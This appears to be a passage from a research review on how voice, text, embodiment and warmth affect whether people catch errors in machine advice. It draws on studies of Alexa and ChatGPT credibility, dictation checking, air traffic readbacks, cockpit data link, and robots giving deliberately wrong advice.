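Sound is only one difference between a smart speaker and a search engine. A smart speaker also replies to a spoken question as a person would, and people may already have opinions about the product. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) separated some of these differences by adding a typed chatbot to the comparison. In two preregistered experiments, 1,222 people read a static Wikipedia-style page, watched a recording of ChatGPT typing its answer, or watched a video of Alexa speaking. The wording was the same in all three.

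Anderl and colleagues also improved on the earlier set of errors. They wrote a true and a false version of every answer and showed each version to different people, so the choice of topic could not explain the results. In the first experiment, each false answer contained two to four errors. Some were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject. One answer's advice for meeting a wolf was to make loud noises so that it would not notice you.

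The researchers then compared how far apart people rated the true and false versions. A smaller gap means that people distinguished them less well.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa and the static page | Smaller gap with Alexa (p < .001) | Smaller gap with Alexa (p = .008) |
| Alexa and the typed chatbot | Smaller gap with Alexa (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |
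| Typed chatbot and the static page | No significant difference (p = .212) | Smaller gap with the chatbot (p = .029) |

People did worse with Alexa than with the static page in both experiments. Comparing Alexa with the typed chatbot comes closest to isolating the effect of speech, because both seem conversational, but that difference appeared in only one of the experiments. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation each make people less discerning. They suggest that people expect a conversation partner to try to tell the truth, and extend this expectation to machines that reply as a person would. They also cite research in which people found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text equally credible when the display made the conversation less obvious.

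Timing could also explain some of the apparent effect of conversation in the chatbot's results. The chatbot's typed answer appeared gradually, at a speed the reader did not choose, whereas the static page appeared all at once.

Brand names don't seem to matter, since results were much the same for participants in the second experiment who saw or heard unbranded versions. General trust in the products doesn't explain the pattern either. Participants told Anderl and colleagues that they trusted online encyclopedias most overall, yet they found the same information less credible on the encyclopedia page than from either conversational agent.

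Listeners in both experiments found the answers harder to process than readers did, which counts against the idea that speech persuades because it is easy to take in. Listeners also reported about as much mental effort as readers, so if they were paying less attention, there is no sign that they knew it. Both findings rest on people's own accounts of their thinking, which may miss a good deal.

All four experiments used Alexa's voice, so their results may not hold for other voices. Accent alone can change the result. When 199 American students heard true and false answers in synthetic American voices, they rated the true ones about 12 points more accurate on a 100-point scale. With synthetic British voices, the gap was only 8 points. That reduction of about a third is similar to the one Gaiser and Utz found when they switched from text to speech. Accent didn't have this effect on ratings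 of how believable or authentic the information was.

Utz is an author of both Alexa studies, so the main finding about credibility comes largely from one research group. Results from other groups are mixed. Gaiser and Utz cite research on messaging apps that found no difference in credibility between audio and text, although video seemed more credible than either.

### Adding a voice to text

If people can see an answer while a voice reads it out, they can look back at the words, so any effect of the voice must come from something other than speech being transient, such as the voice's human-like quality. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone received written answers, and about half also heard a synthetic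 female voice read them aloud.

People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as slightly more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they saw just as much risk in relying on a wrong answer. They were also no less likely to say they would check the answers against other sources. The last rating is the most relevant to catching errors, although people who say they would check an answer may not do it.

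Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, re-analysed the data from 1,485 of these participants. They again found higher accuracy ratings with the voice, but the effect was small (odds ratio 1.12, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22, where 1 means no effect) and did not vary with age. This estimate is more plausible than the original one, whose standard error of 0.004 made the finding look far more certain. The original models of risk and checking had standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04 for the same comparison.

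More importantly, Cohn and colleagues state that all the system's information was accurate to the best of their knowledge, so participants had no errors to miss. Those who gave higher accuracy ratings after hearing the voice were, if anything, closer to the truth. The experiment can't show whether the voice would also have raised belief in false answers.

A smaller experiment by Tessitore et al. gives little reason to expect a large effect. Participants used ChatGPT for story-based tasks, either reading or listening to its answers, and completed a nine-item questionnaire. Listeners expressed more trust in technological systems generally (p = .019, d = 0.59). They did not differ significantly from readers in how truthful they found ChatGPT or how much they doubted its accuracy, which are the questions closest to error detection. The one positive result is also weak evidence, because if modality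 made no difference and the nine items were independent, there would still be about a 16% chance of at least one p-value this low.

In research on health information from language models, participants trusted the information more when it came through a text interface than through the other interfaces.

### Following spoken recommendations

Speech seems to affect choices more consistently than it affects trust. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023) covers five experiments with 6,103 adults, who were more likely to follow recommendations they heard than ones they read. The effect appeared with both human and automated voices, and whether the choices were hypothetical or had real consequences.

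*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an earlier poster by the same researchers, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, describes several studies. In one, 396 people chose among three options in various product categories after one option was recommended. In another, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to complete the one they picked. A third study, with 724 people, compared spoken recommendations with handwritten and typed ones. People followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though the source of the spoken ones seemed less human to them.

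That result is hard to explain if speech persuades mainly by seeming human. The 2023 paper proposes that the transience of speech is partly responsible, because listeners feel some urgency to settle the matter and taking the recommendation is a quick way to do so. If that is right, a flat, robotic voice could increase reliance as much as a warm one, and making the voice less human would not help.

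None of these choices had a wrong answer, so following the advice was not a mistake. Mariadassou and colleagues also had 592 people hear or read headlines about bad events in various places, then rate how appealing each place was as a travel destination. Listeners found the places less appealing than readers did, but did not differ significantly from them in how much they believed the headlines. Speech may therefore change what people want to do without making them more likely to believe what they are told.

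The fifteen voice-shopping experiments in *Not-so Easy Listening* suggest a different reason people follow spoken advice. Comparing the options was harder for listeners and put more load on their working memory. They were also less able to tell the options apart, so they chose the recommended item more often. A traveller who hears three train options and a recommendation might take the recommended one simply because they have lost track of the other two.

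The same difficulty also made shoppers more likely to put off choosing. Some listeners seem to have realised that they couldn't compare the options properly, and waited. If they had just been more trusting, they should have accepted the recommendation. An experiment that recorded only whether people took the advice would miss this sensible response to poor information.

Given these findings, people could plausibly rely too much on bad spoken advice. Someone who feels hurried, or who can't remember the alternatives, has less chance to notice that the recommended option is worse. But people might become more careful when a recommendation is plainly wrong, and experiments on matters of taste can't test this.

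### Working with an assistant by voice

Research on two-way voice conversations has mostly measured outcomes other than whether people catch errors. In a four-week experiment, for example, 981 people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not whether anyone noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

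*Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026), a pilot study, comes closer by examining how people use generative AI, by voice or by text, for tasks that have to follow set rules. Voice significantly reduced the quality of the results. It also appeared to make people's trust match the AI's trustworthiness less well, and expertise appeared to offer some protection, but both findings were only tendencies and need a full experiment before anyone relies on them.

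The evidence for the drop in quality is stronger, but it doesn't show that people overlooked errors. People gave the AI more fragmented instructions when they used voice, and poor instructions could lead to poor work even if people noticed every mistake in the replies. To test whether voice makes people miss more errors, researchers would have to hold the AI's answers constant, as Gaiser and Utz did, or ask people to check finished work that they hadn't requested themselves.

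Shi and Xue suggest that talking to an assistant feels so easy that people mistake this ease for a sign that they have thought carefully. This seems to conflict with Anderl and colleagues' study, in which listeners found speech harder to process than text. Both could be right if talking to an assistant feels easy but following its spoken answers is hard, which would make those answers harder to check.

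## When people monitor a machine by ear, which errors do they catch?

Researchers have directly counted missed errors in two listening tasks that predate AI assistants. People who dictate to a device without looking at it must listen for its mistakes when the text is read back. Air traffic controllers must listen for mistakes when pilots repeat instructions back to them. In both cases the listener knows the correct words, so not knowing them can't be the reason for a missed error.

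### Checking dictation by ear

Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, had people dictate phrases and then listen to a synthetic voice read out what the speech recogniser had written. The participants missed more than half of the recogniser's errors. Hong (2018), in *Accessible Human-Error Interactions in AI Applications for the Blind*, adds that they most often missed errors in which several words in a row sounded like another word or words.

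Speech recognisers are prone to mistakes that sound like the right words, because they choose words to fit the sounds they receive. If a recogniser writes "OU" for "owe you", a reader can see the problem at once. But a synthetic voice reading "OU" aloud reproduces the sound the person originally made, so even an attentive, suspicious listener has almost nothing to detect. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), people found only 27% to 36% of errors such as "OU" for "owe you" or "proto type" for "prototype".

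Hong and Findlater also tested ways to make the errors easier to hear. Participants found more of them when the voice paused for 150 milliseconds between words, which stops neighbouring words from running together, and fewer when it spoke at 300 words per minute. Playing the sentence twice made no difference, which is surprising if the main problem with speech is that it doesn't last. A second hearing doesn't help when the error sounds like the correct wording. It is also less useful than looking back at text, because a reader can go straight to the doubtful word.

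Experience with synthetic speech doesn't seem to help much either. Hong and colleagues compared 12 blind people, nearly all of whom listened to synthetic speech every day, with 12 sighted people, most of whom did not. The blind participants found 42% of the errors in their dictated messages, and the sighted participants 38%. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of ten points. Message length had a clearer effect. Participants found about 40% of errors in messages of one or two sentences but only 25% in longer ones. In interviews, both groups had said such errors were easy to find.

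### Slowing down the doubtful sentences

Speech recognisers usually calculate a confidence score for each transcript. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) used this score to decide how to play the text back. The 48 participants each dictated 40 short sentences, heard each transcript once, and judged whether it matched what they were supposed to have said. Playback was at normal speed, slow throughout, slow only for low-confidence transcripts, or at normal speed with a beep before low-confidence transcripts.

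| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words per minute) | 80% | 4.52 s |
| Always slow (140 words per minute) | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Slow only when the recogniser was uncertain | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Beep when the recogniser was uncertain | 79% | 5.42 s |

Compared with slowing all the audio, selective slowing raised accuracy by nine percentage points, a relative gain of 12% (p = .002). It also cut total time by 11%, mostly because people had less slow audio to hear. After the audio ended, they took about two seconds to decide in every condition. The comparison with normal speed matters more in practice, but selective slowing's five-point gain over normal speed was not significant (p = .1).

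It's also unclear why selective slowing worked. If listeners mainly need more time, slowing every sentence should have helped too, and it didn't. Nowrin and Vertanen had told participants how each kind of playback worked, so a slow voice also warned them that the transcript might be wrong. In a pilot study, the confidence threshold flagged 85% of the wrong transcripts and did not flag 75% of the correct ones. If it did as well in the main experiment, someone who ignored the words and rejected only the slow sentences would have been right between 75% and 85% of the time. The participants' 85% may therefore have come largely from the warning and less from their own listening. The beep gave the same warning and produced a lower score, though not significantly lower.

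If selective slowing helps mainly by warning people of possible errors, it could encourage automation bias, with people relaxing whenever the voice speaks at normal speed. Errors the recogniser is confident about would then become harder to catch. Overall accuracy can't show whether this happened, because it counts both caught errors and correct transcripts that people accepted.

The 80% accuracy figure also overstates how well participants caught errors, because they only had to judge whether a transcript contained any. When they had to point to the errors, they found 49% of them. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of substituted words, but only 2% of added words. In one transcript, "I do recommend your book" became "I really do command your book group", and a listener could notice "command" without noticing "really". Participants also had to press a small plus sign between two words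 to report an added word, which may have discouraged some from doing so.

### How often controllers catch a wrong readback

Air traffic controllers have more training than these volunteers and far more reason to pay attention. After a controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller is supposed to correct any mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded several studies in which analysts reviewed recordings and counted the wrong readbacks that controllers failed to correct.

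*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers controllers who handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers those who handle arrivals and departures. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) also covers traffic between airports, in the area around Kansas City.

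| Study | Hours of recordings | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, between airports | 47 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, arrivals and departures | 48 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, between airports | 10 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

The first and last figures are based on very few errors. With two misses out of nine, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 55%. The 40% figure is more reliable, and *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reports the same rate from studies of control towers. It also mentions a study of arrivals and departures that found a rate of 92%, but that study's analysts used a different method and counted many more readbacks as wrong.

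In each of the three studies, fewer than one readback in a hundred was wrong. By the rule for the best threshold given earlier, a checker who weighed misses and false alarms equally should object only when the evidence favours "wrong" by at least 99 to 1. A missed error can do more harm than an unnecessary query, but it rarely does. Chen and colleagues estimate that an aircraft ends up on a runway without permission about once for every 163,000 wrong readbacks that controllers miss. Some of the misses may therefore reflect a high threshold for objecting. We can't tell whether they do, because the studies don't give the number of correct readbacks that controllers queried.

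Controllers also missed some types of errors more often than others. In the 1996 study they missed 55% of wrong headings and 50% of wrong speeds, but only 24% of wrong radio frequencies and 21% of wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that an unusual altitude or frequency stands out because controllers hear the same ones all day. Controllers can also miss an error because they hear the numbers they expect, even though the pilot has swapped them. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller did not correct it.

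Another exchange, from the 1993 study, suggests that memory matters too. In one readback, the pilot gave the speed as 300 knots instead of 200 and then got the air pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but missed the speed.

### Voice against text in the cockpit

Aviation research has also compared speech with text directly, which the dictation research has not. Data link systems send a controller's instructions to a screen in the cockpit. In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, Helleberg and Wickens (2003) had 15 flight instructors fly a simulator while receiving instructions by synthetic voice, as text, or both at once. Each instruction contained two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude and a radio frequency. The pilots had to read it back, carry it out, and keep looking outside for other aircraft.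 They could take notes, except on a final flight, when they heard the instructions and had to remember them.

| | Voice | Text | Both | Voice without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the message read back wrongly | 10% | 3% | 4% | 20% |
| Average time to spot another aircraft | 38 s | 30 s | 34 s | 36 s |
| Gaze on the instruments | 56% | 60% | 60% | not recorded |
| Gaze on the outside view | 19% | 22% | 22% | not recorded |
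| Gaze on the notepad or message screen | 14% | 11% | 11% | not recorded |

The instructions contained no planted mistakes, so the first row shows how well pilots took in a message, not whether they could spot a faulty one. Retention still matters because people can't check what they don't remember. Voice also delayed pilots' detection of other aircraft but didn't significantly change the share they spotted, which was about 79% overall.

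These results are the opposite of what many engineers expected. Pilots who heard their instructions looked away from the instruments 44% of the time, compared with 40% for those who read them. Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate mental resources, so two tasks interfere less when one uses the eyes and the other the ears. Because flying is mostly visual, spoken instructions should have left the pilots' eyes free for the instruments and the sky.

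Memory explains much of this. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) cites research showing that sounds begin to fade from working memory after about two seconds unless the person keeps repeating them. The pilots wrote the instructions down to avoid forgetting them, but had to look away from everything else to do it. Each look at the notepad lasted 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the message screen. Real pilots have the same trouble with long messages. In the 1996 recordings, readbacks of instructions with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of all readbacks but 51% of the wrong ones.

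Speech also interrupts other tasks. Pilots who got both voice and text divided their gaze in nearly the same way as those who got text alone, but they held their heading and altitude less accurately. Helleberg and Wickens conclude that the voice pulled attention away from flying even though it barely changed where the pilots looked. They point to a similar result in *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998), a simulator study of 14 airline pilots. The pilots started dealing with spoken messages sooner than written ones, but the spoken messages disrupted their ongoing tasks more.

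Not every experiment favours text. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens and other colleagues tested 12 pilots and found that visual presentation had a modest disadvantage because it drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays* found that voice let pilots look up for an extra 3 to 3.5 seconds per minute, but voice did better on no other measure.

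### When each channel works better

Speech is better when the message is short enough to hold in mind, the person's eyes are needed elsewhere, and a quick response matters more than avoiding an interruption. Text is better for several numbers at once, for anything the person must compare or remember, and for errors that can be seen but not heard. Lennertz and colleagues note that mistakes still happen with text, since a controller can send the wrong message and a pilot can misread it. If the pilot then acknowledges the message with a key press, the controller has no chance to hear the misunderstanding.

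The channel that is better for detecting a problem may interfere more with a person's other work. In *When is Less More?*, people monitored a simulated patient's vital signs while doing a manual tracking task. They noticed abnormal readings faster on a screen than by sound, but their tracking suffered least with sound. With both, they noticed abnormal readings no faster than with the screen alone, and their tracking suffered most. Adding a voice to a screen, or a screen to a voice, can therefore make a busy person worse at their other work.

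These findings apply most directly when an AI assistant repeats a request before acting on it. A traveller who asks for a ticket on the 22:40 train and hears the assistant confirm the 23:40 is much like a controller listening to a readback. Both know the right answer, and both are listening to a short message with a single wrong digit. Controllers sometimes miss such errors, which suggests that the traveller will too. If the assistant misspells the name on the ticket, the traveller may be unable to hear the mistake.

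The miss rates don't carry over to open-ended answers, where people could miss more errors or fewer. Errors that sound like the correct wording are common in dictation but should be rarer in an assistant's answers, where a false claim and a true one usually use words that sound different. But people who ask open-ended questions often don't know the correct answer, and the reply may run to many sentences without the fixed phrases that help a controller know what to listen for.

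Memory limits are more likely to carry over because they don't depend on the subject matter. Even with a notepad, trained pilots made about three times as many mistakes with spoken instructions of two to six items as with written ones. A spoken answer that compares four trains by departure time, price and number of changes contains twelve items, and most listeners won't be taking notes.

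## Do a face, a body or physical presence make people accept more wrong advice?

A face or body doesn't make a spoken answer easier to check. But the traveller may think a robot on the station concourse is more competent than a loudspeaker, or feel rude contradicting it, and so accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. The experiments that come closest to testing this mostly find small effects or none. People often follow a machine's wrong advice, but they follow advice from a box with cameras about as often as advice from a humanoid robot.

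Experimenters can separately vary several of the ways a robot differs from a phone. Human-like appearance is how human the machine looks, for example whether it has a face or a camera lens. Human-like behaviour includes gestures, a varying tone of voice and reactions to what the person does, some of which are possible in plain text. Physical presence depends only on whether the robot is in the room or on a screen, so a fair test keeps its speech and movements the same in both cases.

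### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested physical presence with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, the researchers showed 135 students pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike. The students then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the students said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, they chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

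The robot told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with participants in six of the twelve rounds whether or not they had been right. Nobody told them afterwards who had been correct. For 66 participants, the robot was physically in the room, about two metres away. It was a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with a moving face. The other 69 saw a projection of the same height at about the same distance, which spoke and moved identically.

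Participants reversed 58.3% of their choices when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8% when it agreed. Their first choices were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Their decisions to fire or withdraw went against their first identification in 61.9% of disagreements. None of these results differed significantly between the physically present robot and the projected one.

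As a rough estimate, these averages also suggest that participants had some ability to tell when the robot was wrong, but not much. The robot disagreed at random, and in about 72% of disagreements it was wrong because it contradicted a correct choice. The averages imply that participants gave in to about 53% of its wrong objections and 72% of its right ones. If refusing to switch counts as flagging an error, the hit rate is 47%, the false-alarm rate is 28%, and d′ is about 0.5.

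Participants who switched to the robot's answer had been less sure of their first choice than those who kept theirs, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100 compared with 66. Switching didn't make them any surer, as their average afterwards was 48.

### Why 58% says little about the robot's body

Every participant in the first experiment received advice from the humanoid robot, and nobody received it as text or from a plain machine. The reversal rate therefore measures how much unsure people respond to a second opinion, and it doesn't show that people can't resist a humanoid robot. Only the comparison between the present and projected robots tests the effect of the robot's physical presence, and it found no difference. This doesn't mean that robots have no influence, because the advice had a strong effect in both groups. Together, the findings suggest that people in doubt followed the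 advice and that it mattered little whether the robot was in the room.

Text alone can be at least as persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were about 50% confident switched to a chatbot's false answers an estimated 82% of the time. The tasks were very different, and the chatbot could argue for five minutes while the robot mostly stated a verdict. Still, the robot's 53% is not evidence that a body adds much to the persuasiveness of text.

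Following the robot wasn't unreasonable either. Participants had been told that it could process the images, and they had seen each symbol only briefly. Twelve rounds were also too few to show that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred this because it disagreed with them half the time. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical participant in about eight rounds, and this one agreed in six, so a participant could hardly have told an excellent adviser from a random one. The reversals are therefore better evidence of overreliance than of poor error detection.

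The null result for presence is also imprecise. Holbrook and colleagues estimated how much presence multiplied the effect of a disagreement on the odds of a reversal. Their confidence interval runs from about a quarter to more than three, so the data are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. Presence slightly raised ratings of the robot's intelligence, from 3.86 to 4.09 out of 5. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also gave in more often, so presence might have had a small indirect effect that 135 participants were too few to detect.

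Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. They seem to have wanted stronger evidence before following advice to kill than before following advice to hold fire.

### Taking away the human shape and the conversation

For their second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues recruited 423 American adults online and gave them the same mission with one of three on-screen advisers. The first was the animated humanoid from before. The second was a motionless device with cameras. It spoke in the same voice as the humanoid and reacted to each choice in the same words. The third looked like that device and explained the task aloud, but during the mission it only displayed its verdicts in a text box.

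| Adviser | Participants | Choices reversed when it disagreed | Human-likeness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 146 | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Device with the same speech | 139 | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Device with a text box | 138 | 65.1% | 2.30 |

The human shape made almost no difference when both machines spoke the same way. Replacing the speech with a text box lowered the reversal rate by three or four percentage points. This is one of the few comparisons of spoken and written advice in which much of the advice was wrong. However, the text box also removed reactions such as thanking participants for changing their minds, so either the voice or the reactions could explain the gap.

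Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human-like interaction modestly increased people's trust in the machine. Their statistical model has significant differences between the advisers, but the signs are the opposite of what that conclusion implies, so the raw percentages are a safer guide. By that measure, people changed about two-thirds of their choices regardless of the adviser.

Overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the machine disagreed. If participants had switched just as often but regardless of whether they had been right, accuracy would have been about 45%, so the averages imply that they abandoned correct choices more readily than wrong ones. The statistical model indicates the reverse. Because the published figures conflict, a reliable d′ can't be calculated for the second experiment, although it can for the first.

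The humanoid did affect people's confidence. Participants who stuck to their choice against its advice lost about 11 points of confidence on average, compared with 7 for those who disagreed with the text box. But participants who switched to the humanoid's choice gained only about 3 points, compared with 7 for those who switched to the text box's. One possible reading is that the humanoid put social pressure on people by making disagreement uncomfortable, without making its advice more convincing.

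Holbrook and colleagues used a visual task, and they note that a human-like machine might have more influence on tasks where its apparent social skills seem relevant, such as judging another person's intentions. A device with cameras looks well suited to classifying photographs but might seem less suited to giving advice about a negotiation.

### A face or a camera lens

In the drone mission, people had little information apart from the advice. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) tested appearance in a task where people could check the advice. The researchers asked 98 students (93 were included in the analysis) to identify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope. For each ship, a system called SAM gave the type and direction of travel. Students could accept its answer or enter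 their own, and they learned at once whether they were right.

SAM was right half the time overall. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze, and always wrong in fog. Students knew it was less reliable in poor visibility, but not by how much. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a single camera eye modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

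The researchers separately varied SAM's tone of voice. One group heard a monotone, and another heard natural rises and falls placed at random. For the third group, SAM's voice rose questioningly on whichever part of its answer was wrong and fell on the parts that were right.

| Version of SAM | d′ | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) | Score on a trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera eye | 2.87 | 5.17 | 4.93 |
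| Humanoid face | 3.06 | 5.36 | 4.93 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 4.99 | 4.55 |
| Random rises and falls | 2.16 | 4.97 | 4.90 |
| Questioning tone on errors | 4.54 | 5.79 | 5.39 |

Carter and colleagues used d′ to measure what they call trust calibration. Adding a face didn't change d′, with the evidence favouring no difference by a factor of about 3.7, and trust scores were identical with and without it. Random variations in tone made SAM seem more human than the monotone did, but they didn't change d′ either. Only the informative tone improved d′, and the improvement was large.

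Carter and colleagues explain this with a model in which people calibrate their trust by learning to predict when a machine will fail. A questioning tone helps them predict this, but a face doesn't. Students who heard the informative tone improved from a d′ of 3.16 in the first block of ships to 3.85 in the last, while those who heard random variations barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.70.

The informative tone was unrealistically reliable, though, because it marked every error and nothing else. The researchers had also trained students to recognise it. Students could have known exactly when to overrule SAM without looking at the ships, by rejecting every answer given in a questioning tone. The large gain mostly shows that people can follow a reliable warning, and a real system can't detect all of its own errors.

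The null result for appearance also has weaknesses. Students who saw the humanoid face rated SAM no more human-like than students who saw the camera eye, perhaps because both versions had a man's voice and a name. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both images rated the face as much more human-like, but the difference may have had little effect on people who saw only one version. Also, d′ doesn't measure whether the face changed students' criterion.

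Older research suggests the effect is small but perhaps not zero. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a human-like face accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of trust and liking, and about 2% of the variation in behaviour such as task performance. Making the face more realistic accounted for 1% of the variation in ratings and made no difference to behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried that some participants had behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted.

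### Warmth and social pressure without a face

An interface can behave like a person without looking like one. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw versions that began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Both versions gave the same answers. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI systems.

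Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = .030), but their accuracy on those questions wasn't significantly lower (p = .347). Both results can hold because each question had two wrong options besides the chatbot's answer, so a participant who recognised that the chatbot was wrong could still pick another wrong answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of error detection here, and agreement is a better one.

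Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was right (p = .057). This estimate is almost the same size as the one for wrong answers, so warmth seems more likely to have made people readier to agree in general than to have worked specifically on errors, even though only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant. A general readiness to agree would do harm in this experiment because half the answers were wrong.

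The evidence isn't strong. Yazan and colleagues adjusted their estimates for participants' confidence and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but warmth may have affected both. The contrast was also mild, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly friendly. They rated its warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

Warmth didn't significantly change whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit. 82 participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots visited them less often.

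Older experiments with plain computers also found social effects. Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, review several by Clifford Nass and colleagues. In one, participants working on a desert survival problem were more likely to follow a computer's suggestions if they and the computer had the same team colour rather than different ones. In another, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they entered the ratings on that machine than when they used another computer or paper, though they denied having been polite. If people are reluctant to criticise a desktop computer when giving their ratings on it, they may also notice a robot's mistake without pointing it out.

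A more human-like interface is not necessarily more persuasive. Grekin and colleagues describe a conformity experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of up to four fictional participants in a text box, beside a stick figure or beside an animated character with facial expressions. The students rated the animated character highest for trustworthiness, competence and social appeal, but they conformed most to opinions in the text box, which the researchers had not expected.

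The study doesn't show that text makes people less careful, because conforming to an opinion is different from missing an error. But it is another case where ratings didn't reliably match behaviour.

### Odd requests and emergencies

The best-known evidence on physical presence comes from an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, which Holbrook and colleagues describe. A robot made strange, seemingly unwise requests, such as to throw books into the rubbish, and people were more likely to comply when it was in the room than when they saw it on a screen.

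Unlike participants in the drone mission, people who heard this request had an obvious reason to doubt it. They may have noticed that it was strange but complied because they felt awkward about refusing or assumed the researchers had a reason for it. Holbrook and colleagues add that later studies haven't consistently replicated the finding that physical robots are more persuasive.

The results may differ because people had different tasks. Refusing a request from a robot that is waiting for an answer resembles refusing a person, so presence may matter more there than in a private judgement about a photograph. The results may also depend on what the physically present robot was compared with. The projection in the drone mission was life-sized and faced the participant, so it may have kept much of the social force of a real robot. These experiments did not directly test either explanation.

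In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided each of 26 people to a room. Later, an alarm sounded and smoke filled the corridor outside. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it navigate badly.

But everyone had a physical robot to follow. No group received the same directions from a screen or a text message, so the study provides no evidence about whether the robot's physical form made people more likely to follow it. People in a smoky building may follow whatever looks like official guidance. The study is still good evidence that seeing a machine fail doesn't always stop people from relying on it.

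### When a home robot contradicts a person's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a household health robot said that it was four o'clock and time for the user's medicine. The user remembered that the medicine was due at five. Participants imagined themselves as the user and said what they would do.

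Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. In some videos it behaved more sociably, with a greeting, gestures, sympathetic remarks and references to earlier conversations. 74% of people who saw those videos followed it, compared with 62% who saw the less sociable version. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .151), but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 12 points.

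The researchers also varied how the robot responded when the user questioned the time. It either repeated what the schedule said or explained how the schedule had changed, including that somebody had edited it on an iPad through a shared family account. When the robot only repeated the schedule, half of the participants thought the user had most likely made the mistake. When it explained the change, only 22% did, and the most common guess was that somebody else had changed the robot's records.

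People's choices were closely related to what they blamed. Of those who blamed the user, 87% would have followed the robot's advice, compared with 46% of those who suspected a fault in the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had altered the information. Here too, some people relied on a system they suspected. Of the 35 who thought the robot was probably at fault, 16 would still have taken the medicine when it told them to, although some of them may have thought that an hour would do no harm.

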